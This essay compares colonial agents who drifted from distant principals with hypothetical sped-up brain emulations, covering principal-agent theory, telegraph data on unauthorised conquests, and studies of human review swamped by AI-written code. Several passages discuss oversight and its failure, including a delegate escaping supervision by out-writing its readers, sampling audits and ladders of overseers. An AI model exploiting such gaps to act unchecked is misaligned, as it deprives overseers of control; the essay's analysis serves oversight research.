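# Distant agents and sped-up minds: where the historical analogy holds and where it fails

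## Distant agents and sped-up minds

From the seventeenth to the nineteenth century, trading companies and colonial governments relied on overseas agents they could not reach for months at a time. Many of these agents came to pursue aims other than those in their instructions. Some writers use this record as a guide to how a human mind might behave if it is someday copied onto a computer and run hundreds or thousands of times faster than the people it works for. To such a mind, those people would seem as slow to answer as a board of directors half a world away.

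Distant agents and sped-up minds both involve delegation. The principal is the person or body that hands over a task, such as a company's directors, a government, or the people who commission a sped-up mind. The agent, or delegate, acts or thinks on the principal's behalf. Drift means a growing gap between what the delegate pursues and what the principal wants, whatever the cause.

In the economic theory of delegation, problems arise when an agent both knows something the principal does not, such as local prices or how hard he has worked, and wants something different from what the principal wants. Either condition alone does much less damage. A better-informed agent who shares his principal's aims will use his knowledge to serve them, though he may still judge badly. An agent with different aims can do little to pursue them if his employer sees every move and can dock his pay. Economists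 measure the cost to the principal in "agency rents", roughly the extra that an agent can collect because nobody can check on him. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* proposes using principal-agent models to judge how plausible particular AI risk scenarios are. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, draws on the same framework to argue that the useful question about an AI system is whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to get there.

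An ordinary career in the English East India Company shows both conditions. A writer, as the Company called its most junior clerks, might have sailed for Calcutta around 1750 in his late teens. A director had nominated him, he had signed covenants to obey the Company's orders, and family or friends had stood surety for his conduct. The voyage round the Cape took about half a year. He served five years as a writer before he could expect to rise to factor and then to merchant, and a man who kept his health often stayed well over a decade. The directors sent his instructions through the governor and council at Calcutta, in long letters about which cloth to buy, at what price and quality, and whom to promote. The same ships brought back what the directors knew of him: copies of the council's minutes, ledgers, invoices, the cloth itself, and occasionally a private letter from someone with a grudge.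 He and his colleagues had written most of these records. If he overpaid a supplier who was also his partner in private trade, the directors might notice the bad price most of a year later. Their rebuke would take about as long again to arrive, and by then he might have died or been promoted or moved up-country.

### Emulation and subjective time

An emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain that thinks and behaves as that person would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may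 write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

The distinction matters for delegation because the appeal of an emulated delegate is that it wants what a known person wants, for the same reasons. An imitation could give that person's answers to familiar questions but different answers to new ones, where a principal most needs help.

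An emulation need not run at the speed of living neurons. The speed factor *k* is the number of hours of thought the delegate has for each hour on the principal's clock, so subjective time is clock time multiplied by *k*. If *k* is 1,000, a principal who sleeps for eight hours wakes to a delegate that has lived through 8,000 hours, or about eleven months. The outside world does not speed up to match. Sandberg (2018) observes that processing speeds remain far from their physical limits while communication and sensing have already reached theirs, and he lists among the dangers of compressed time a loss of control when changes happen too fast to track. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* estimates that at a million-fold speed-up, a signal to the far side of the Earth and back would take three days of the sender's subjective time.

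### The proposal to run researchers fast

The best-known case for building such delegates comes from AI safety. People who worry that AI will advance faster than research on controlling it usually want to slow AI down or make the researchers more productive. The researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, instead proposed uploading the researchers and running them faster. In a talk, he described a plan that he thought might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He discussed it in a 2023 dialogue, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, with Sandberg and with Lisa Thiergart, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The host compared the idea to OpenAI's plan at the time for an automated alignment scientist, but thought a mind of human origin might come with a better guarantee of its values than a language model.

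Most of the dialogue concerns whether anyone could build a brain emulation. The usual argument for optimism starts from reaction times. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster, too fast for chemicals to diffuse any distance beyond the tiny gap at a synapse. Everything else that matters must therefore be electrical and happen at cell membranes. Davidad accepted this argument but objected to the conclusion many enthusiasts draw from it, that a map of the cells' shapes and connections is enough. Membranes contain many kinds of protein that govern how a neuron fires, and a scan would have to measure their densities. He gave about a 70% chance that those proteins would be a blocker, and about a 30% chance that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would be.

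His cost estimate starts from the volume of a human central nervous system, about 1,400 cubic centimetres. The method he favoured swells the tissue elevenfold in each dimension, to about 1.9 cubic metres, and one light-sheet microscope images about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second. Finishing in ten years would take some 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion before research and running costs. X-ray imaging at particle accelerators might cost about $3 billion, but it can label far fewer proteins, so the saving depends on whether protein densities can be predicted from a cell's shape.

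One question the participants left unanswered bears directly on drift. If the software failed to reproduce synaptic plasticity, the way connections change with experience, the upload might resemble the patient H.M., who could form no new lasting memories after brain surgery. Such a mind could hardly drift, because it would retain little of its experience. It would also be nearly useless for research that takes months, so an emulated researcher worth running for subjective years has to be one that experience can change.

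*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 post, gives the most confident answer to how far a sped-up mind would change. It treats a faster copy of oneself as an existence proof that a more capable mind can be almost perfectly aligned with a less capable one. Its author says he would not exploit his own emulation, and he does not believe he would scheme against his original if he were the emulation, even at much higher speed. Both would care about the same family, mathematics and dangers to the world. He distinguishes a weak claim, that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original, from a strong one, that near-perfect alignment is possible, and he thinks the strong claim holds only for some people. He also hopes that emulations could do alignment research at perhaps a hundred times the present speed, if somebody can pause the more dangerous kinds of AI development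 in the meantime.

The same author grants that running an upload at 10,000 times the speed of everything else until it went insane would break the alignment, though he expects competent schemes to avoid that. More importantly, he thinks a one-time upload would tend to drift from its original unless someone took deliberate countermeasures, and would have to keep studying the original just to keep understanding her goals. He suspects that under most dynamics the strong claim decays into the weak one or worse. The argument for near-perfect alignment therefore applies mostly to the moment of copying, and speeding up the upload shortens the clock time over which alignment at that moment remains a good guide.

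A commenter in the discussion thread *A world of competing human emulations* argued that because his own values had changed in ten years, a copy of him running much faster would soon diverge. The author replied that people usually endorse the way their values change. The commenter thought this close to a tautology, since the person doing the endorsing already holds the new values. From a principal's point of view, the commenter is right, because a servant who approves of his own change of heart has still drifted from what the people who sent him wanted, and it is their approval that matters.

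The 2025 argument and davidad's proposal also differ in whom the emulation is supposed to be aligned with. In the 2025 argument, the principal is the original person. In davidad's proposal, the principals are whoever commissions the research, and a perfect copy of a researcher inherits every disagreement the researcher already had with them. *3. Uploading* makes the more general objection that human uploads are not well aligned, yet would share some or all of the advantages of digital minds, such as speed, backups and easy duplication.

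Other critics think the research itself does net harm, even if a finished emulation would be beneficial. They argue that researchers must produce partial emulations first, such as an accurate model of a neuron's learning rule or of a patch of cortex, and that AI developers are better placed than neuroscientists to exploit them. Each stage therefore adds to the harm, but the benefit comes only if the project is finished, and most projects this difficult stall. The work would also be hard to keep secret for so many years among so many people. A project that did not study how neurons learn would avoid this objection, but the emulation it built could not learn.

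This argument depends on a transfer that has hardly happened so far. Its proponents reply that neuroscience has not yet advanced far enough to offer much worth taking, which is possible but hard to test. The 2023 dialogue raises a similar worry, then suggests that short timelines to advanced AI may have made it moot. Critics and supporters alike find a narrower point of theirs harder to escape. Engineers who cannot measure some part of the brain will be tempted to fill the gap with machine learning, and every part filled that way weakens the reason to trust that the result is the same person. A patched emulation might match its original for half a minute and diverge over weeks, for reasons that have no counterpart among distant agents in Calcutta.

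### Brain emulation in 2026

No human emulation exists, and none is close. In the most thorough recent survey, Zanichelli and colleagues find meaningful progress only in small organisms. No team has yet simultaneously recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at single-neuron resolution. The nearest attempts reached about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the nervous system in the worm *C. elegans*. The largest volume of human brain imaged finely enough to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre. Of the roughly 16,000 cells identified there, proofreaders had fully checked 104.

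Work on the fruit fly is further along and has attracted the largest claims. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder, in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, reported that the company had connected a model of over 125,000 neurons to a simulated body. It added that the brain model was based on a paper Philip Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, and that Eon had not released the new part, the link to the body. According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, the 2024 model uses measurements of which neurons connect and at how many points. Its builders gave every neuron the same firing threshold and time constants, because nobody can measure these cell by cell. Some of the model's predictions, but not all, held up in living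 flies. A newer map of a male fly's nervous system prompted many demonstrations in which virtual flies played video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, then looked at the code he could find and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a larger plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will spend five years collecting. Its feasibility is still in question, and the resulting model may be a simulation in the sense above. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* puts the first human emulation within the next few decades but rules out the next few years. It estimates that a full wiring map of a mouse brain could now take about five years and cost about $100 million, whereas a 2023 estimate allowed up to 17 years and billions of dollars for proofreading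 alone.

Speed is another obstacle. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, even simplified models at the scale of a mammal's brain are hard to run in real time (a speed factor of one) on current computers, mainly because the computers lack enough memory and fast enough links between chips.

### The analogy as an argument

Set out in steps, the argument from history to sped-up minds looks like this:

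1. Agents who worked far from their principals often drifted.
2. The cause was that they spent long periods without correction.
3. An emulation running much faster than its principals would also spend long periods, in subjective time, without correction.

Conclusion: such an emulation would drift.

The first premise is well documented, though how often and how far agents drifted varied widely. The third follows from the definition of the speed factor, as long as nobody slows or pauses the run to check on it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, which is a causal claim about history.

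In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out a way to examine arguments from analogy. She compared gas molecules with billiard balls. Both move and collide, and these shared properties form the positive analogy. Colour, which billiard balls have and molecules lack, belongs to the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of properties that we don't yet know to be shared or not, and these can yield new predictions. The difference in colour doesn't weaken the analogy, because colour doesn't affect how the balls bounce, but a difference in whatever makes them bounce would defeat it. Likewise, for the analogy with distant agents to hold, whatever caused drift in the historical case must also be present in the new one.

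| Feature | Company servant | Sped-up emulation | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods without correction | Yes, because of slow ships | Yes, in subjective time, unless someone pauses the run | Positive |
| Private profit and a career | Yes | None in an isolated run, unless the principal creates them | Mostly negative |
| Ties to a local society | Yes | None if it runs alone; unknown if many run together | Negative or neutral |
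| Change through experience | Yes | Yes, if the model can learn; how much is unknown | Neutral |
| Principal can halt the agent at once | No | Yes, if the principal controls the machine | Negative |

The main objection to the analogy comes from the second and third rows. On this view, company servants drifted because they had fortunes to make, careers to protect, and partners and patrons nearby, and slow mail let them get away with it. Of the two conditions for failed delegation, delay explains why the agent knew more than his principal, but not why he wanted something different. An emulation alone with a research problem has no supplier to overpay and no family to marry into. Without such motives, the long silence might be harmless.

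I would not call the objection decisive, since an emulation could acquire different wants by other routes.

According to the 2025 post, an upload would drift even without a foreign culture around it, because it goes on living and its original does not keep pace. Emulated researchers might also work in teams, and a team that ran together for subjective decades would be a society of sorts. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, holds that faster minds may reach any given cultural distance sooner, and recommends accepting this where the change resembles what biological humans would have gone through anyway. That may be reasonable advice for a civilisation, but it is little help to a principal who wanted a particular piece of work done.

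The clerk in Calcutta had slow mail, private trade and local partners all at once, so we cannot separate their effects in his case. Better evidence would come from agents who waited equally long for letters but differed in their pay or the company they kept, or from agents who faced the same temptations with faster mail.

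## Slow mail and slow readers

Colonial agents waited months for replies because letters had to travel. A sped-up mind's message would reach the principal in a fraction of a second, but the mind would still have to wait while somebody read it, thought about it and wrote back. The two waits might feel similar to the delegate, but the faster transmission that shortened the first would do almost nothing to shorten the second.

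### The reply interval

The reply interval is the time between sending a question and receiving the answer. In the delegate's subjective time it comes to:

subjective reply interval = *k* × (transmission + reading + deciding)

The terms in brackets are in clock time. Transmission covers the time the question and the answer each spend in transit. Reading starts when the question arrives, so it includes any night or weekend before someone opens it. Deciding includes any meetings, checks and second opinions the principal wants before answering.

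An ordinary human agent has a speed factor of one, and before the telegraph, transmission made up most of the total delay. *Inadvertent Expansion*, the political scientist Nicholas Anderson's book about territory that great powers gained without their leaders' orders, gives two reply times. In 1850, when the explorer Gennadii Nevelskoi annexed the Amur basin to Russia on his own initiative, it took at least five months to send him a message from St Petersburg and get a reply. In 1852, when Commodore George Lambert set off a war in Burma, an exchange with London took about four months. News was slow even within North America. Andrew Jackson attacked a Spanish fort in Florida on 6 April 1818, and the news reached Washington on 4 May.

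Transmission adds little delay for a sped-up mind. Optical fibre carries signals at about 70% of the speed of light, so a question to the far side of the Earth and its answer would spend about a fifth of a second in transit. At *k* = 1,000, the delegate would experience that as about three minutes. If the principal takes an hour to read and decide, the delegate waits another 42 subjective days.

| Principal's turnaround | Wait at *k* = 10 | Wait at *k* = 100 | Wait at *k* = 1,000 |
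|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 10 minutes | 1.7 hours | 17 hours |
| One hour | 10 hours | 4 days | 42 days |
| One day | 10 days | 3.3 months | 2.7 years |
| One week | 10 weeks | 1.9 years | 19 years |

At *k* = 150, a one-day turnaround feels as long as Nevelskoi's five months, and at *k* = 3,600 a one-hour turnaround does. The principal's habits therefore matter as much as the computer's speed. At *k* = 1,000, if the principal answers within the hour, her delegate waits much less time than Nevelskoi would have. If she answers the next day, the delegate waits more than six times as long as Nevelskoi would have. A committee that takes up questions once a week makes the delegate wait longer than any sailing ship would have.

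Long waits also discourage questions. In his paper on time compression, Sandberg points out that the slowest participant sets the pace of an exchange, which gives fast systems a reason to deal mostly with one another. Engineers already try to minimise requests to slow subsystems. A delegate that waits six weeks for each answer will want to save its questions for important matters, and it will have to judge for itself which ones qualify. While it waits, it could do other work, or guess the answer and proceed. If it guesses wrong, it may have built six weeks of work on the guess by the time the correction arrives.

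### What the telegraph changed

The telegraph is a better test of the effect of delay than the clerk's career in Calcutta, because it sped up agents' mail but left many of their temptations in place. Officials at the time thought the telegraph mattered. In November 1878 the British colonial secretary, Michael Hicks Beach, wrote of his agent in southern Africa, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph". Shortly afterwards the agent conquered Zululand on his own initiative.

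Anderson (2022), in *Push and Pull on the Periphery*, found that people on the periphery, acting without authority from the centre, had started nearly a quarter of the great powers' territorial expansions. *Inadvertent Expansion* gives the fullest account of his data, which cover 258 acquisitions between 1816 and 2014. He counted an acquisition if a great power used coercion to take territory outside its own borders and meant to keep it. Someone else had to live there or claim it, and failed attempts were excluded. He classed a case as unauthorised if no leader in the capital, such as the head of government or the foreign, defence or colonial minister, had approved it beforehand. For nearly every unauthorised case, he relied on a primary source or at least two secondary ones.

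He could classify 251 of the 258 cases, and 55 of those (22%) were unauthorised. He also recorded whether the territory had a station on the global telegraph network when the great power took it.

| | Unauthorised | Authorised | Share unauthorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph station in the territory | 10 | 121 | 8% |
| No telegraph station | 45 | 75 | 38% |

The raw gap could mislead, since the telegraph spread while much else was changing and tended to reach nearby places first. Anderson therefore ran a regression that controlled for the year, the distance from the capital, whether the acquisition was part of a wider war, and whether it took the form of annexation or conquest. He also controlled for the risk of a clash with another power and for the state's capacity to gather information, whether it was a democracy, and its relative strength. With these controls, a telegraph station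 was associated with a 23-percentage-point lower probability that an acquisition was unauthorised (standard error 7.4 points, 95% confidence interval roughly 9 to 38 points). The result held when he used logistic regression, tried other measures of political regime, and controlled for each great power and each region in turn.

After accounting for the telegraph, Anderson found that unauthorised conquests were about as common far from the capital as near it. This is what we should expect if distance loosened control mainly by slowing communication.

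The 38% is a share of conquests, not the chance that an agent beyond the telegraph's reach would defy his government. Anderson compares unauthorised conquests with authorised ones, so his data leave out any officer who could have seized a province but obeyed orders not to. The telegraph could even have lowered the unauthorised share without making any agent more obedient, if it helped capitals to order more conquests. A government might also have heard of an unauthorised seizure early enough to reverse it, in which case the data would omit it as a failure. Anderson acknowledges that failures are missing, and thinks it plausible that unauthorised attempts failed more often than planned ones, which would make his count of them too low.

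Anderson also says that slow communication was neither necessary nor sufficient for unauthorised expansion. Great powers directed 75 acquisitions from the capital even though the territory had no telegraph station. *Inadvertent Expansion* also lists ten unauthorised acquisitions where the territory did have one. Six were seizures of German colonies during the First World War, when the confusion of war may have loosened control. Another was Manchuria, which the Japanese army invaded in 1931. The government in Tokyo had modern communications with its officers there, but Anderson concludes that it could not control them because the army had become too independent of civilian government.

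The telegraph did not help a government whose officers ignored its orders. Thomas Robert Bugeaud, who fought for France in Algeria, recommended burning instructions to avoid the temptation of reading them. Cables also reached coasts long before interiors, and even with a fast line, leaders still depended on their distant agents for facts.

This partly supports the argument from history to sped-up minds. Delay seems to have made it easier for agents to present their governments with a fait accompli, an unauthorised act already complete when the government hears of it. In Anderson's account, however, delay caused harm because agents and their governments already wanted different things.

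### Cures for a slow reader

The telegraph shortened the wait for a reply by cutting transmission time, but transmission is already a tiny part of a sped-up mind's wait. Instant transmission would save the delegate at most three subjective minutes out of 42 days. To shorten the wait much further, somebody must either slow the delegate down or find an overseer who reads and decides faster.

Sandberg expects that computers could speed up the parts of governance that involve processing information or applying well-defined rules, but he thinks people will still need time on the human scale to make sense of a new situation and deliberate about it. A delegate will mostly need to ask about new situations, because it can look up the rest in its instructions.

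A principal can also decide in advance. Stock exchanges do this with circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading when the market behaves in a specified way. Circuit breakers act at the speed of the market because nobody has to deliberate. But as Sandberg warns, they stop only the events that somebody described beforehand, which can create a false sense of security. The East India Company's standing orders about cloth and prices had the same weakness.

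Slowing the delegate is more dependable. In the simplest version, the principal pauses it whenever it asks a question, so that it experiences no wait at all. She can do this only if she controls the machine, and it costs her a great deal of speed. Suppose the delegate works for *w* subjective hours between questions, and each answer takes *D* hours on the clock. Each cycle then yields *w* hours of thought and lasts *w*/*k* + *D* clock hours, which gives:

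effective speed = *w* ÷ (*w*/*k* + *D*)

A delegate with *k* = 1,000 that checks in after every 40 hours of work has an effective speed of 38 if answers take an hour. If they take a day, its effective speed is 1.7, not much faster than an ordinary colleague. A computer ten times as fast would still leave it at 1.7, because the delegate spends nearly all its time waiting for the principal.

She can recover the speed by letting the delegate work longer between questions. To keep half of it, she needs *w* = *k* × *D*. With one-hour answers, that means 1,000 hours, or 42 days, of unsupervised thought at a stretch. With one-day answers, it means 2.7 years. Pausing spares the delegate the waits shown in the earlier table, but to keep even half the speed, the principal must accept stretches of unsupervised work just as long.

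That is still better than the colonial case, because a paused delegate can't do anything rash while it waits. The principal can also choose how to make this trade-off and later change her mind, whereas a government in 1850 could not choose to get faster answers from the Amur.

### A principal who barely changes

While a colonial letter was at sea, a war might begin or a ministry fall at home, and the orders that arrived might come from people no longer in office. In the six months or so between the invasion of Manchuria and Japan's decision to keep it, a Japanese prime minister fell. A delegate at *k* = 1,000 would live through six months in under four and a half hours of its principal's time, in which little might change at home.

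This removes one of the better excuses for disobedience. An officer on a distant frontier could say, sometimes truthfully, that his government had written his orders for circumstances that no longer existed. A sped-up delegate can seldom say this about circumstances at home. Its principal almost certainly wants the same thing this afternoon as she did this morning, even if the delegate has lived through many weeks in between, so it doesn't need to guess whether her policy has changed.

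The delegate's own work does move on while it waits. If it asks whether to pursue some line of research and hears back 42 subjective days later, it may have finished the work, abandoned it or discovered that the question made no sense. Sandberg describes the general problem in terms of control theory, where a slow controller has to act on old data, like someone steering a boat who turns the rudder too late and makes it sway from side to side. In the colonial case each party had an outdated picture of the other, but with a sped-up mind nearly all the outdated information is on the principal's side.

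The principal's aims are likely to change much less in a week than the delegate's, so if the two want different things by the end of it, the delegate has almost certainly changed. That ought to make drift easier to identify than it was for a company whose directors came and went while its employees were abroad. On Friday, the principal could restate her aims in much the same words she used on Monday and compare them with the delegate's account. But a delegate whose values had shifted might still describe her aims accurately, so she would also need to check what it had been doing.

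### Complete records, few readers

Colonial governments learned what their agents chose to tell them. Anderson quotes a historian who says the real power of local officers in Russian Central Asia lay in "their monopoly of information". The officers pressed for action and also supplied the only facts anyone could use to test their arguments.

An emulation would have no such monopoly over the record if its principal controlled the computer. She could keep every message it wrote and, given enough storage, every state of the simulated brain, and the emulation would have no say in what she kept. But nobody knows how to read a long chain of reasoning from a log of simulated neurons, so at least at first, the useful part of the record would be whatever the emulation put into words.

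Even that part would be too long to read. Suppose a person reads ten times as fast as the delegate would write at ordinary speed. One reader could then cover 10/*k* of the output, or 1% at *k* = 1,000. Keeping up would take a hundred people reading around the clock, or about 420 working forty-hour weeks, and they would then have to explain their findings to one another. The reading term in the formula also grows, because a delegate that has worked for six weeks has six weeks of work to report.

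No one can measure this on an emulation, but software companies have begun to see a mild form of it with AI coding tools. The most detailed measurement is in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues normally review before it is added. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of new requests as the work of AI.

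The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests receiving | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

According to the researchers, the company kept pace by routing work around human review. Reviewers did not become faster readers. The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Careful review also stayed slow. Before volume took off, the slowest tenth of requests with a written human comment took about 63 hours or more from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

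By the measures available, this did no obvious harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and they were no more likely to be fixing bugs after an AI-written change than to be adding features. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects and code that will be hard to maintain. They studied one company, an enthusiastic adopter with no limits on its AI budget, where developers chose when to start using the tools. Perhaps much of the review that disappeared had been a formality. But a threefold rise in volume was enough to roughly halve the share of work that drew a written comment from a human reader, and nobody has tried a thousandfold rise.

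Other projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI help closed without explicit review. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) looked at leading open-source AI projects and found more code with less human comment per line, and far less still for accounts that run automated fleets of AI agents. They argue that the volume of output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything that experts could not understand. If they are right, a sped-up emulation could escape its principal's supervision by writing more than she could read, even if it were no cleverer than she is.

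A complete record still has one large advantage over a colonial dispatch because it lets the principal choose what to look at. The Company's directors could compare the papers they received, but those papers never included a clerk's private bargain with a supplier. A principal with the full log can read pages at random, and the delegate cannot know which ones. If she reads a fraction *f* of the record, and *m* items in it would reveal a problem, her chance of seeing at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*. When she reads 1%, she has a 95% chance of seeing evidence of a habit that leaves 300 traces, but a 1% chance of seeing evidence of an act that leaves a single trace. Random checks would therefore have been a good way to catch a clerk who overpaid the same supplier every season, but a poor way to catch a commodore about to start a war. In either case, the reader has to recognise the evidence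 when she sees it.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a version of sampling that tests the overseers. Independent auditors would pick a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible for it to explain it without AI assistance, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. If they could not, work on that piece would stop until they could. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance scheme for frontier AI that requires such understanding for work to continue.

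### A ladder of overseers

The remaining solution is a faster reader. If a human cannot follow a delegate running at 1,000 times human speed, perhaps an emulation running at 100 times human speed can. A second emulation, at 10 times human speed, could supervise the first, and the human could supervise the second. Each overseer would then supervise someone only ten times faster than itself.

| Position | Speed | Clock time for one hour of its own thought | How long the next one down waits |
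|---|---|---|---|
| Human principal | 1 | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Slower overseer | 10 | 6 minutes | 10 hours |
| Faster overseer | 100 | 36 seconds | 10 hours |
| Delegate | 1,000 | 3.6 seconds | – |

The ladder works very well for any question that the faster overseer can settle. The delegate waits ten hours of its own time for an hour of the overseer's careful attention, instead of the 42 days it would wait for an hour of the human's.

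The ladder doesn't speed up the answer to a question that only the human can settle. If each overseer spends an hour of its own time before passing the question up, and the human spends an hour deciding, the answer takes about 67 minutes of clock time. For the delegate, that is a wait of 46 days, slightly longer than if it had asked her directly. The ladder therefore speeds up supervision only to the extent that the human lets others decide.

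That makes each overseer a delegate too. The one at speed 100 knows far more about the work than the human does, acts on her behalf, and might come to want something different. It lives through 800 hours, more than a month, during her eight-hour working day, and through a century in a calendar year. Any effect that long experience has on a sped-up researcher could also occur in this overseer, but ten times more slowly. Sandberg notes that people can leave the control of fast processes to automation, but then they have a delegation problem.

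The overseers also bring back part of the old monopoly on information. The faster overseer chooses what to report to the slower one, which then chooses what to report to the human. She can still pull pages from the raw log, so she is better off than a minister in St Petersburg. But she has time to read very few pages, and she may need an overseer to explain them.

Steps of ten may be too large in any case. If people read ten times as fast as they write, an overseer ten times slower than the agent below it would have just enough time to read everything that agent wrote, with none left to think about it or report. Steps of five would leave half the overseer's time free, but a ladder up to speed 1,000 would then need four overseers between the human and the delegate. Steps of two would need nine. Smaller steps make each overseer's job easier, but the principal has to trust more overseers.

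Companies are already building the lower part of such a ladder out of AI systems rather than emulations. The automated reviews in the study by He and colleagues are one example, and the company in that study also began approving some changes automatically towards the end of the period. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that staff had no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read the output of another. He thought people had still been reading the code a model generation or so earlier.

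AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the wider problem of supervising systems whose work exceeds what people can check. Their formal methods have shown progress in limited settings, but Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using them in production. The automated reviewers now in use are mostly a practical response to a backlog, and researchers have only begun to measure how many bugs these reviewers catch.

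## Private profit and careers

If company servants drifted from their employers' aims mainly for money, a sped-up mind that has no use for money should be much safer than a clerk in Calcutta. The trading companies offer some evidence on whether money was the main cause. They all waited months for news, but they differed in how they paid and policed their agents and in how much opportunity those agents had for private profit.

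### How an agent got rich

Economists call the underlying problem hidden action. The principal sees the results of the agent's work but not the work itself, and the results depend partly on luck. A director in London who unpacked a bale of poor cloth could not tell whether the weavers had had a bad season, the clerk had been lazy, or the clerk had kept the good cloth for himself.

The fur trade is the simplest case. The Hudson's Bay Company, founded in 1670, sent metal goods and provisions to trading posts in northern Canada, where its agents exchanged them for furs. *The Agency Problem of Empire*, an unpublished working paper by Hill that is mainly about colonial governors, explains how an agent could rob the company. He bought the best pelts with the company's goods and poor pelts with his own, then swapped them. The company still received the right number of furs, and it paid for his food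 and passage while he competed with it.

In Asia an agent could do much more. Suppose a clerk of the English East India Company heard that a certain cloth would sell well at another Asian port. His position got him credit from suppliers, so he could buy the cloth on credit, send it in a Company ship, and have a colleague sell it at the other end. The Company bore much of the cost and he kept the profit. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, calls this a multi-task problem, since the same man traded for the Company and for himself. He would give more attention to the trade that paid him better.

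Ship captains did the same on a larger scale. The Company allowed them some cargo space of their own, and many used it to trade from port to port within Asia when they had orders to sail home.

The clerk could not take the Company's shares or run its affairs, so he wanted a fortune he could carry back to Britain before the climate killed him. If he owed his post to one director's nomination, he also had reason to please that director, whose wishes might differ from those of the Company as a whole.

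Governors had less to gain from trade and more from their careers. Sir Bartle Frere, governor of the Cape, was the agent whom Hicks Beach could not control without a telegraph. According to Hill, Frere and a colleague falsified their reports to make it look as if the Zulu king was about to attack the colony of Natal. The resulting war cost Britain £4.9 million, more than twice the value of British exports to the Cape in 1871. Hill cannot establish why Frere did it. Frere may have wanted a larger colony, or given in to settlers who hoped for cheap land. He may also have hoped for a reward, since the empire often promoted men whose disobedience had succeeded. Such promotions encourage agents to take risks, because the agent is promoted if he succeeds and the government pays for the war either way.

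### What dismissal cost him

An employer who rarely catches anyone can still deter theft by making the penalty severe. The Royal African Company, which traded in enslaved people from West Africa, relied heavily on bonds. Another person, usually not a relative of the agent, publicly promised to pay a fixed sum if the agent misbehaved. Hill reports that the sum was often as much as ten times the agent's annual salary.

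High pay is another deterrent. Economists use the term "efficiency wage" for pay above what the agent could earn elsewhere, because he would lose the difference if his employer dismissed him. Suppose this premium is *B* a year, the agent expects to serve *n* more years, and dismissal would reach him *x* years after the offence. At an interest rate *i*, the standard form of the formula Hill uses gives:

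cost of dismissal = *B* × [(1 + *i*)^−*x* − (1 + *i*)^−*n*] ÷ *i*

With a premium of £100 a year and interest at 5%, the cost varies as follows:

| Years he expects to serve | Dismissal arrives after | Cost to him |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18 months | £897 |
| 15 | 5 weeks | £1,028 |
| 3 | 18 months | £131 |

Faster mail raises an agent's loss from dismissal by about 15%, while the loss is nearly seven times as large in a long career as in a short one. Short careers may help explain why the Royal African Company did worse than the Hudson's Bay Company. The Royal African Company's agents signed contracts for two or three years, many died, and almost none of the rest renewed. Deterrence also depends on the chance of being caught. If the employer detects one theft in ten, a loss of £897 deters only thefts worth less than about £90.

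Promotion works much like high pay, except that the agent gets the premium later. A clerk in his fourth year at Calcutta was close to becoming a factor, with better opportunities to trade, so he had more to lose than a new arrival.

The Hudson's Bay Company tried most of these methods. In the 1680s it told one of its captains, William Bond, to swear that he would not trade privately and would try to stop others from doing so. Broyles, in *The Master's Measure*, recounts that Bond refused until the company threatened to discharge him. The company also demanded bonds, inspected cargo and kept strict accounts. According to a University of Oxford case study, generous yearly rewards discouraged the chief factors who ran the company's posts from trading on the side.

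An employer can also allow some private trade and control its terms. *Covenant Servants*, a history of employment on Hudson Bay, describes servants who trapped or traded for themselves and split the proceeds with the company or with the captain of the supply ship. Permitting private trade gives the agent less reason to hide it and gives the employer another privilege to withdraw.

### Whether the remedies worked

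Historians used to doubt that any of this did much good. According to the abstract of a research project funded by the US National Science Foundation, nearly all of them believed that a company's agents were its worst enemies, although few had checked the archives to see how much the agents took.

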